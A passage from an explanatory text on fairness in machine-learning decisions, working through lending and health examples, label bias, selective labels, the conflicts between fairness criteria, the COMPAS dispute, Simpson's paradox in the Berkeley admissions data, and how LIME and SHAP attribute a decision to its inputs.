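With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than White or Asian people who would not. The scores also predicted default less accurately for minority groups. Equalised odds is expensive for the lender because it must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as an advantage. Under a single threshold, a group whose outcomes the model predicts badly bears the consequences and can do nothing about them. Under their criteria, the lender loses money instead, which gives it a reason to collect better information. US lending regulators, however, have dismissed the kind of separate thresholds the correction needs.

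### Levelling down

A lender can close a gap between two groups' rates by raising the lower rate, lowering the higher one, or both. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group worse off without helping the other group.

Levelling down can be the cheapest way to satisfy a criterion. Suppose that each default costs the lender in the example 5 units and each good payer turned away costs 1. Raising the true positive rate in Group B from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 20 defaulters and 40 good payers, at a net cost of 20 × 5 − 40 = 60. Lowering the rate in Group A from 0.6 to 0.5 turns away 60 good payers and about 3 defaulters, at a net cost of about 60 − 3 × 5 = 45. A method that minimises cost under equal opportunity would therefore lower the rate in Group A and approve nobody new in Group B.

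The harm is more serious in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. The hospital can reclassify some uncertain cases among Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the hospital can't accept any more false alarms, it can still close the gap by moving White patients from high to low risk, which means missing more of their cancers.

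Making the groups equal usually lowers the higher rate as well as raising the lower one, because the method is also set to keep as much accuracy as possible. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy least, since the model's predictions are least certain there, and both groups have borderline cases. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions where the predictions are more certain.

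Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from the user guides of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In each reported example, the rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. The software's standard output would not show this, because it usually gives only the difference between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which most methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of every group. The toolkit examples are too few to show how often lenders or hospitals equalise groups by making some worse off, and they don't show how much of each fall was avoidable.

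As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group. If the lender had to approve at least 60% of good payers in each group, it would have to raise the rate in Group B, and lowering the rate in Group A wouldn't help it meet the minimum. Somebody still has to choose the minimum and accept the loss of accuracy. A minimum is also harder to meet when capacity is limited, because a clinic that can scan only 1,000 people a year can't offer more scans to one group without taking some from the other.

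### When the labels are wrong

An auditor can't observe the true outcome Y directly and has to use the recorded label, which may be wrong. Suppose 400 borrowers in Group B repaid their loans, but the loan servicer recorded 100 of them as defaulters. The lender's model approves 80% of the recorded repayers and 20% of the recorded defaulters in each group.

| Group B | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|
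| Repayers recorded correctly | 300 | 240 |
| Repayers recorded as defaulters | 100 | 20 |
| Defaulters | 600 | 120 |

The auditor uses the records to calculate a true positive rate of 240/300 = 0.8 and a false positive rate of 140/700 = 0.2 for Group B. Group A has the same rates, so the auditor finds no gap. In fact, the model approves only 260 of the 400 good payers in Group B, or 65%, compared with 80% in Group A.

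This happens when the misrecorded people have something in common that the model can detect. For example, if the servicer made its errors on one type of loan, the model would learn to reject people with that type of loan. If the errors were random instead, the misrecorded people would look like other good payers, and a model that approves 80% of good payers would approve about 80 of these 100. The true rates would then be 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups. But the auditor would calculate a false positive rate of (80 + 120)/700 = 0.29 for Group B and report a gap that doesn't exist. A lender that applied the correction would change its decisions to remove that gap.

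Hardt and colleagues warn that the label may be unreliable or biased, and that choosing a good one takes knowledge of the field. Their own credit example counts people as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on any account, which is a loose proxy for whether they would default on the loan a lender is considering. A group with an 18% chance of falling that far behind on some account has only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

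### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to judge how ill they were. US health systems use such algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. This one predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year and did not use race as an input. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with unusually full access that included its inputs, its scores and the label it predicted.

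The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores for calibration, not equalised odds. The scores are calibrated if Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome.

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, so the finding doesn't depend only on how doctors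 record diagnoses.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments and lower trust in doctors. They also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

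They then trained three new models on the same features, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

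In this experiment, changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, so the label was a source of the disparity. However, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with one that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

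Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band.

Even the better label is imperfect, because doctors can count only the conditions they have diagnosed. The Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so some of their illnesses may be missing from the records.

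### When equal opportunity can make up for wrong labels

Enforcing a fairness criterion on biased labels can lead to the right model. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for equal opportunity when some good payers in the disadvantaged group are wrongly labelled as defaulters.

Suppose the best possible model would approve 100 people in Group B, of whom 80 would repay. If the records wrongly show half of those 80 as defaulters, the 100 people appear as 40 repayers and 60 defaulters. A learning procedure that only minimises errors would reject them all. Under equal opportunity, rejecting every good payer in Group B would mean rejecting every good payer in Group A too. Because Group A's labels are correct, this would add many errors, and the procedure makes fewer errors by approving the right people in both groups.

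Equal opportunity can recover the best model only if that model passes the equal opportunity test on the biased records, which it does if the recording errors are random. When the servicer in the loan example misrecorded good payers at random, the true positive rate in Group B stayed at 0.8, because the errors removed the same share of approved and rejected good payers. The false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.29, so equalised odds would rule out the best model. Blum and Stangl find that equalised odds can recover the best model if good payers in Group B are missing from the data, but not if the data record them as defaulters.

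The proof rests on several conditions:

- The two groups have the same base rate, and the best model is equally accurate for both.
- Each good payer in Group B has the same chance of a wrong label, whatever their features.
- Group A's labels are correct, and Group A is large enough to outweigh the errors in Group B. If Group B is at most a quarter of the data, for instance, the result holds as long as the best model is wrong about fewer than a third of people.
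- The lender has unlimited data and can use a different rule for each group.

The loan table fails the first condition because its base rates differ (0.6 and 0.4). The second condition fails when a servicer's errors depend on the type of loan. A model can then satisfy equal opportunity on the records while approving 65% of good payers in one group and 80% in the other. The health-cost label probably fails the second condition too, because shortfalls in spending depend on access to care, not on chance. A lender would need outside evidence about how the errors arose before relying on this result.

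### When the labels are missing

Researchers call outcomes such as loan repayment selective labels, because a lender sees them only for the people it approved. In the loan table, the lender sees outcomes for 480 good payers in Group A and 320 in Group B, all of whom it approved. The true positive rate among people with known outcomes is therefore 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that an equal opportunity gap calculated this way is always zero, however many good payers the lender rejected.

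If the auditor assumes nothing about the rejected applicants, the gap between the groups' true positive rates could be large in either direction. The 560 rejected people in Group B might all be good payers or all be defaulters, so the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 320/880 = 0.36 to 1, compared with 0.52 to 1 in Group A.

Valdrighi and colleagues fill in the missing labels with predictions and work out how errors in those predictions distort the result. For each group:

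measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / s)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender rejected, e is the average error of the predictions for them, and s is the share of the whole group counted as good payers after the predictions are added. Suppose the predictions for Group B show 20 good payers among the 560 rejected applicants, when there are really 80. Then r × e is −0.06, s is 0.34, and the measured true positive rate is 0.94 instead of 0.80. Predictions that are too pessimistic about rejected applicants make the lender look better than it is.

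It follows from the formula that the auditor can be sure the true gap is at most ω if two quantities are each no larger than (1 − v)ω/2. The first is the gap measured with the filled-in labels. The second is the difference between the two groups' values of r × e / s, and v is the larger of those two values. If v is 0.2 and the auditor will tolerate a true gap of 0.10, each quantity can be at most 0.04.

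The auditor can't observe e, because it concerns people without labels. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people whom the lender accepted at any stage, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. This works only if the lender has accepted some such people, and if the link between features and repayment stays the same over time. It also requires that, among people with the same features and group, the lender's decisions are unrelated to who would repay. In simulations on partly artificial data, their method came close to the fairness of one that had every label.

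*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) examines what a regulator can establish when decisions may depend on information outside the records. In that case, its results apply only to yes-or-no outcomes, and only when accuracy is measured as the share of wrong decisions and fairness as the difference in selection rates. Selection rates can be calculated without outcome labels, so only the accuracy is uncertain. The results therefore don't bound the gap in true positive rates, but they can sometimes prove that a better decision rule exists.

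In the proof, the regulator fills in each missing label as if the current rule had been right about that person. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups, and the difference in selection rates between them is no larger, then it is better whatever the missing outcomes were. The method needs some known repayers and some known defaulters for every combination of recorded features. A lender that has always applied a strict cut-off to a score based on those features can't supply them, because it has no outcomes for anyone below the cut-off.

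Under stronger assumptions, Liu and colleagues can calculate the exact trade-off between accuracy and fairness, including for other measures of each. Every applicant must have had some chance of approval, and among people with the same recorded features, approval must be unrelated to group and to whether they would repay. A lender can ensure this by approving people at random, with probabilities that depend only on the recorded features. The second condition can fail when staff also use unrecorded information, such as impressions from interviews or details in documents. If an underwriter rejects applicants who sounded evasive on the phone, approved applicants with the same recorded features may be more likely to repay than the rejected ones, and their outcomes would then be a poor guide to the rejected applicants' missing labels.

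## Conflicts between criteria, and causes that group rates cannot identify

The model in the loan table satisfies equalised odds but fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. No lender that makes any loans could satisfy all three criteria with these applicants, because the groups have different base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that no test could meet them all.

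### Predictive parity against equalised odds

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains one conflict with a single equation. In a group with base rate p, approved good payers make up p × TPR of the whole group, where TPR is the true positive rate. Approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the good payers' share of everyone approved:

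PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Group A in the loan table, this is 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2. For Group B, it is 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the lender wants Group B to have the same PPV as Group A, 0.857, and to keep its true positive rate of 0.8, Group B's false positive rate must fall to 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.089, or about 53 bad loans instead of 120. The lender would then satisfy predictive parity but no longer equalised odds, because Group A's false positive rate is still 0.2.

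A stricter threshold would not achieve even this. At the raised threshold used earlier, the PPV in Group B is only 200/260 = 0.77, and the lender already rejects half of the group's good payers. The lender would need a model that predicts better for Group B than for Group A.

The equation follows from counting, so it applies to human decisions as well as models. Both criteria can be met at once if the base rates are equal or if the lender makes no bad loans.

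### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses records from Broward County, Florida, and classifies scores of 5 or more as higher-risk. Here a false positive is a defendant who scores 5 or more but does not reoffend, so the error harms the defendant.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
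|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those who did not reoffend) | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate (not flagged, among those who reoffended) | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value (reoffended, among those flagged) | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

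The table fits two descriptions of COMPAS. ProPublica concluded from the error rates that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed it, replied that a higher-risk classification meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race.

The false positive rate is 1.91 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova's equation gives this figure as the product of three ratios between the groups: 1.63 for p/(1 − p), 0.85 for (1 − PPV)/PPV and 1.38 for the true positive rate. If Northpointe had made the PPVs equal and left the true positive rates alone, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 2.25 times as high. With equal PPVs, the equation requires only that the false positive rates or the false negative rates differ, not that the gap be this large.

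The gap in false positive rates matters even if no tool could avoid it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. If the extra time were 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would on average serve 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6, months more than white defendants who would not reoffend.

COMPAS comes close to predictive parity by race, but when women are compared with men it comes close to equalised odds instead. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that the error rates are about the same for both sexes, but that 51% of flagged women faced a new charge, compared with 64% of flagged men. ProPublica notes that Northpointe offers a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

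ProPublica's dataset uses new arrests as an imperfect label for new crimes. It also contains too many reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2%, against 45.1% in the original data. Correcting this changes the predictive values but barely affects the error rates, because each error rate covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not.

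### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions, which in lending would be:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
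- Balance among good payers: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance among defaulters: their average score is the same in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the features predict every outcome perfectly. This holds however the lender produces the scores. It holds even if the lender knows the exact share of good payers for every combination of features, so collecting more records of the same kind can't remove the conflict.

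The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of good payers in each group. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good payers, which the two balance conditions make the same in both groups. In the loan table, this gives one equation per group:

Group A: 400x + 600y = 600

Group B: 600x + 400y = 400

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including one in which the lender gives everybody the same score.

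### How close a lender can get

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that few organisations need exact equality. Suppose a lender accepts differences of up to γ between the groups in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy, and the base rates differ by g. Bell and colleagues calculate the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet this standard:

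share = 4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. That figure makes the lender's position look better than it is, because many of those pairs describe useless models, including a coin flip.

When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with PPV, they found no simple formula, so they counted solutions by computer. They conclude that a 5-point tolerance leaves many possibilities when base rates differ by less than 20 points. The base rates in the loan table differ by exactly 20 points, just outside that range. If the lender let Group B's rates differ from Group A's by the full 5 points, with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.15, Group B's PPV would be 0.79, which is 6.6 points below Group A's. A more accurate model could keep all three differences within 5 points. With a true positive rate of 0.90 in both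 groups and false positive rates of 0.10 in Group A and 0.07 in Group B, the PPVs are 0.93 and 0.90.

Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets. For each task, a program looked for a list of people that met all three limits even though 30% of the people on it had been included by mistake.

| Task and groups | Base rates | List sizes that worked (share of all people) |
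|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, by sex | 21% and 24% | All |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | None |

Near-equality is therefore often possible, but a small difference in base rates does not guarantee it, especially when the outcome is rare. The program also used everyone's actual outcome to choose the list. A lender has to choose using only the features, and may be unable to find such a list even if one exists.

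Changing the data until the base rates match is a riskier way to avoid the conflict between criteria. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but when the researchers used data from an audit study to measure the disparity, about 10% remained.

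### Demographic parity against equalised odds

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examine another pair of criteria. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If equalised odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves:

gap in selection rates = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

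In the loan table, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the whole 12-point gap. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender is no more likely to approve good payers than defaulters, as happens when it approves applicants at random or approves everyone.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with an invented bank where the base rate is 0.33 for experienced applicants and 0.10 for young ones. In each cell, the rate for experienced applicants comes first.

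| How the bank selects | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| To satisfy equalised odds | 0.43, 0.34 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| To satisfy demographic parity | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.26 |

The result was known before 2026. Bargh and colleagues credit a similar one to a 2020 paper, and Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted the conflict. The later work applies it to auditors who have no labels and can compare only selection rates, as in some Dutch investigations of profiling. Such auditors cannot tell from these rates whether error rates are equal.

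An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for its purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests basing that choice on how errors affect people. In a detention decision, a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. For a screening test that leads only to a further check, equal false negative rates may matter more. A doctor who reads a score and sets one threshold needs the score to be calibrated.

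### Different error rates under one threshold

Gaps in error rates can also arise when a lender treats all applicants with the same risk the same way. Suppose a lender has perfectly calibrated scores and approves everyone who scores above 0.5, whatever their group. The invented applicants below have the same base rates as those in the loan table, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Score | Group A: applicants (would repay) | Group B: applicants (would repay) |
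|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 (360) | 100 (90) |
| 0.6 | 300 (180) | 325 (195) |
| 0.2 | 300 (60) | 575 (115) |

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, but its rates differ between the groups because more of Group A's applicants have scores of 0.9. It approves 90% of good payers in Group A and 71% in Group B, which could be mistaken for a threshold that disadvantages Group B. Among approved borrowers, 77% in Group A repay, compared with 67% in Group B, which could be mistaken for a more lenient threshold for Group B.

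Researchers call this problem infra-marginality. A lender that holds one group to a higher standard does so at the margin, among the riskiest people it will accept. Error rates and repayment rates are averages that also include people far from the margin. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) therefore argues that differences in error rates reveal more about the shapes of the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, applying one threshold to a calibrated score produces false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3% for groups with base rates of 50% and 30%.

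The same problem affects outcome tests, which look for discrimination by comparing how often decisions turn out well in each group, so a biased lender can pass them. Suppose the lender in the example approves all 300 people with a score of 0.6 in Group A but only 75 of the 325 in Group B. Its approved borrowers in Group B are then 100 people with a score of 0.9 and 75 with a score of 0.6, and 135 of these 175 repay. That is 77%, the same as in Group A, although the lender rejects 250 people in Group B whom it would have accepted in Group A.

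Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory.

Infra-marginality is a reason to doubt that a gap in error rates proves unequal treatment, but it does not show that the lender played no part in the gap. The shape of a risk distribution depends partly on which features the lender collects. If the lender had no useful information about individual members of Group B, it could give all 1,000 a score of 0.4. That score would be calibrated, and the lender would reject them all at the same 0.5 threshold. Better information would separate the good payers from the rest, so the missing features would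 be a source of the gap.

### Two causes with identical rates

All the criteria so far depend only on the outcome, the person's group and the score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such a measure oblivious because it ignores the features and how the model uses them. They prove that no oblivious measure can distinguish two situations that seem to call for different judgements.

G is 1 for Group A and −1 for Group B, and Y is 1 for repayment and −1 for default. In both scenarios, the groups are the same size, and 88% of Group A would repay, compared with 12% of Group B.

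In the first scenario, the lender knows each applicant's financial record, F, which equals Y plus standard normal noise, and the language they speak at home, L, which always matches their group, so L = G. The most accurate score is F + L. Two applicants with the same financial record but different home languages therefore get scores 2 points apart, which looks like profiling.

In the second scenario, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth, W. The chance of repayment depends on wealth alone and is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)), so the most accurate score is W. Group A is richer. Each member's wealth is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 2 with probability 0.88 or on 0 with probability 0.12. For Group B, the centres are −2 and 0, with the same probabilities.

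Call the most accurate score R in either case. The two scenarios give R the same relationship to group and repayment:

1. In the first scenario, R = G + Y + noise. In Group A, it is centred on 2 for the 88% who repay and on 0 for the rest. In Group B, it is centred on 0 for the 12% who repay and on −2 for the rest. These are the distributions of wealth in the second scenario.
2. Before the lender sees R, the probability of outcome Y in group G is proportional to e^(GY). The probability of then seeing a score of r is proportional to e^((r − G)Y). Their product is e^(rY), in which G has cancelled out, so the chance of repayment at a score of r is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), as in the second scenario.

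Every oblivious measure therefore has the same value in both cases. For example, if the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, the true positive rates are 0.98 in Group A and 0.50 in Group B, and the false positive rates are 0.50 and 0.02. Equalised odds fails by the same amount whether the lender is profiling people by language or assessing their wealth.

The repairs are very different in the two scenarios. In the first, the lender can satisfy equalised odds by ignoring language and using F alone. In the second, it has to use W − G, which subtracts a point from everyone in Group A and adds one for everyone in Group B, so an applicant from Group A needs 2 units more wealth than one from Group B to get the same score. Some people would defend that adjustment, for instance because past discrimination caused the difference in wealth, but they would need an argument about history, which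 cannot be drawn from the rates.

An auditor who can see the features may still be unable to identify the causes. If the data contained all three and W always equalled F + L, either account of the causes would fit. To choose between them, the auditor would have to know what the features mean and how they arose. Hardt and colleagues conclude that passing or failing their own criterion proves neither fairness nor unfairness, and that a failure should prompt further investigation.

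The loan table has the same limitation. One lender could produce every count in it by approving applicants above a certain income, and another could produce the same counts by approving applicants from certain neighbourhoods. Removing neighbourhood as a criterion might reduce the second lender's gap but would not change the first lender's, because the first lender never used it.

Adding more criteria would not solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the records of two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another one, even when the base rates are equal. For example, two groups might have the same average score and the same share of people above 0.5, but different shares above 0.8. The theorem guarantees only that some difference remains, and that difference may not matter.

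Matsui Smola and Smola infer that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm", because any model that ignores group membership would pass every fairness test if the groups had identical records. But a difference in the data need not affect decisions. If two groups differ only in where they live, any gap in a lender's decisions comes from using neighbourhood, and the lender can remove it by leaving that variable out.

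### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed the figures in *Science* in 1975. The following table covers the six largest departments, labelled only by letter in the published data.

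| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Across all six departments, the disparate impact ratio is 0.68, well below four-fifths. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and the gaps against them in the other two were small. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If both sexes had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates for men and for women, the overall rates would have been about 39% for men and 43%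 for women. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Splitting the data by department is right, and the overall gap is misleading, if applicants chose their departments freely and the question is whether admissions staff treated men and women alike. But the table would be the same if the university had discouraged women from applying to departments A and B, or had given fewer places to the subjects that women preferred. The choice of department would then be one of the ways the university disadvantaged women, and splitting the data by department would hide it.

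The split by department can mislead even about the admissions staff. If women expected unfair treatment in department A, perhaps only the strongest of them applied there. Their admission rate of 82% could then be lower than their qualifications deserved, although it is 20 points above the rate for men. Splitting the data again by exam results might reveal this, but that split could also mislead if the exams were biased. To choose between these readings, an investigator needs evidence from outside the table, such as how the university recruited applicants and decided how many places each department had.

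## How LIME and SHAP explain one decision, and how bias escapes them

Hardt and colleagues' two lenders had identical error rates, although one used applicants' home language and the other their wealth. An explanation tool would distinguish them because it works from the model's inputs. It would show that home language lowered each Group B member's score by a point at the first lender, and that the second lender never used it. LIME and SHAP, the best-known tools for explaining a single decision, both run the model on altered versions of one person's record.

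### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but close to a straight line for people similar to one applicant. LIME finds that line in five steps:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's record and change some of the values in each.
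2. Run the model, f, on every copy, c, to get a score f(c).
3. Give each copy a weight, π(c) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real record. Close copies count most, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model, g, that uses only a few features and makes Σ π(c) × [f(c) − g(c)]² as small as possible.
5. Present the coefficients of g as the explanation.

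The choice of σ matters when the model is not linear. Suppose a score rises by 0.02 for every $1,000 of income up to $30,000 and then stays flat. LIME explains the score of an applicant who earns $25,000 using copies with incomes of $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $40,000. If σ is $5,000, the fitted line rises by 0.019 per $1,000, close to the model's 0.02. If σ is $20,000, the copies on the flat part get more weight, and the line rises by only 0.011. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear explanation may fit if the model bends sharply even close to the applicant, but the user can check how well the line fits the copies.

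LIME can help people find a source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanations gave high weights to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanations made this flaw in the data easy to see, while the high accuracy had hidden it.

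### How SHAP works

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. The calculation starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature receives the change in the expected score at the moment it is revealed. This change can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over every possible order:

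φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, φ_i is the attribution of feature i, n is the number of features, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The attributions always add up to the applicant's score minus the average score.

Lundberg and Lee show that no other attributions of this additive form meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But this holds only once somebody has defined v(S), and there are two common ways to do so:

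- The interventional version keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and fills in the others from a reference set of people, without regard to the applicant's values.
- The conditional version fills in the other features only from people who share the applicant's values for the features in S.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the conditional and interventional versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming independent features, which in practice gives the interventional version.

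### A neighbourhood score worked both ways

Suppose a lender's score is 2 × z, where z is 1 for applicants from some neighbourhoods and 0 for everyone else. Groups A and B are equally large, and z is 1 for 80% of Group A and 30% of Group B. The average of z is 0.55, so the average score is 1.1. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 1, it approves 80% of Group A and 30% of Group B, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.375.

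An applicant from Group B with z = 0 has a score of 0. Neighbourhood is the only input, so SHAP assigns it the whole difference from the average score, 0 − 1.1 = −1.1. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its average, here 2 × (0 − 0.55). LIME would give neighbourhood a coefficient of 2, the effect of moving from z = 0 to z = 1 rather than a comparison with the average.

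Now suppose the lender adds group as a second input, but the model ignores it, so the scores don't change. SHAP needs the expected score for each set of known features.

| What is known about the applicant | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Group B | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| z = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B and z = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The versions differ only in the second row. The interventional version draws z from all applicants, so knowing the group doesn't change the average score. The conditional version draws z from members of Group B, whose average score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

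Two features can come in two orders. In each line below, the first bracket is the change when the feature comes first, and the second is the change when it comes last.

Interventional SHAP:

- Group: ½ × [(1.1 − 1.1) + (0 − 0)] = 0
- Neighbourhood: ½ × [(0 − 1.1) + (0 − 1.1)] = −1.1

Conditional SHAP:

- Group: ½ × [(0.6 − 1.1) + (0 − 0)] = −0.25
- Neighbourhood: ½ × [(0 − 1.1) + (0 − 0.6)] = −0.85

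Both pairs add up to −1.1. An applicant from Group A with z = 0 also has a score of 0, and interventional SHAP gives that applicant the same explanation. Conditional SHAP instead gives the Group A applicant +0.25 for group and −1.35 for neighbourhood, although the model treats the two applicants identically.

Neither version shows whether the lender is justified in using neighbourhood, because SHAP does not use outcome labels. In one city, 90% of applicants with z = 1 and 60% of the others might repay, regardless of group. In another, neighbourhood might be unrelated to repayment. The lender would have a business reason for its score only in the first city, but every attribution above would be the same in both.

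### The case for each version

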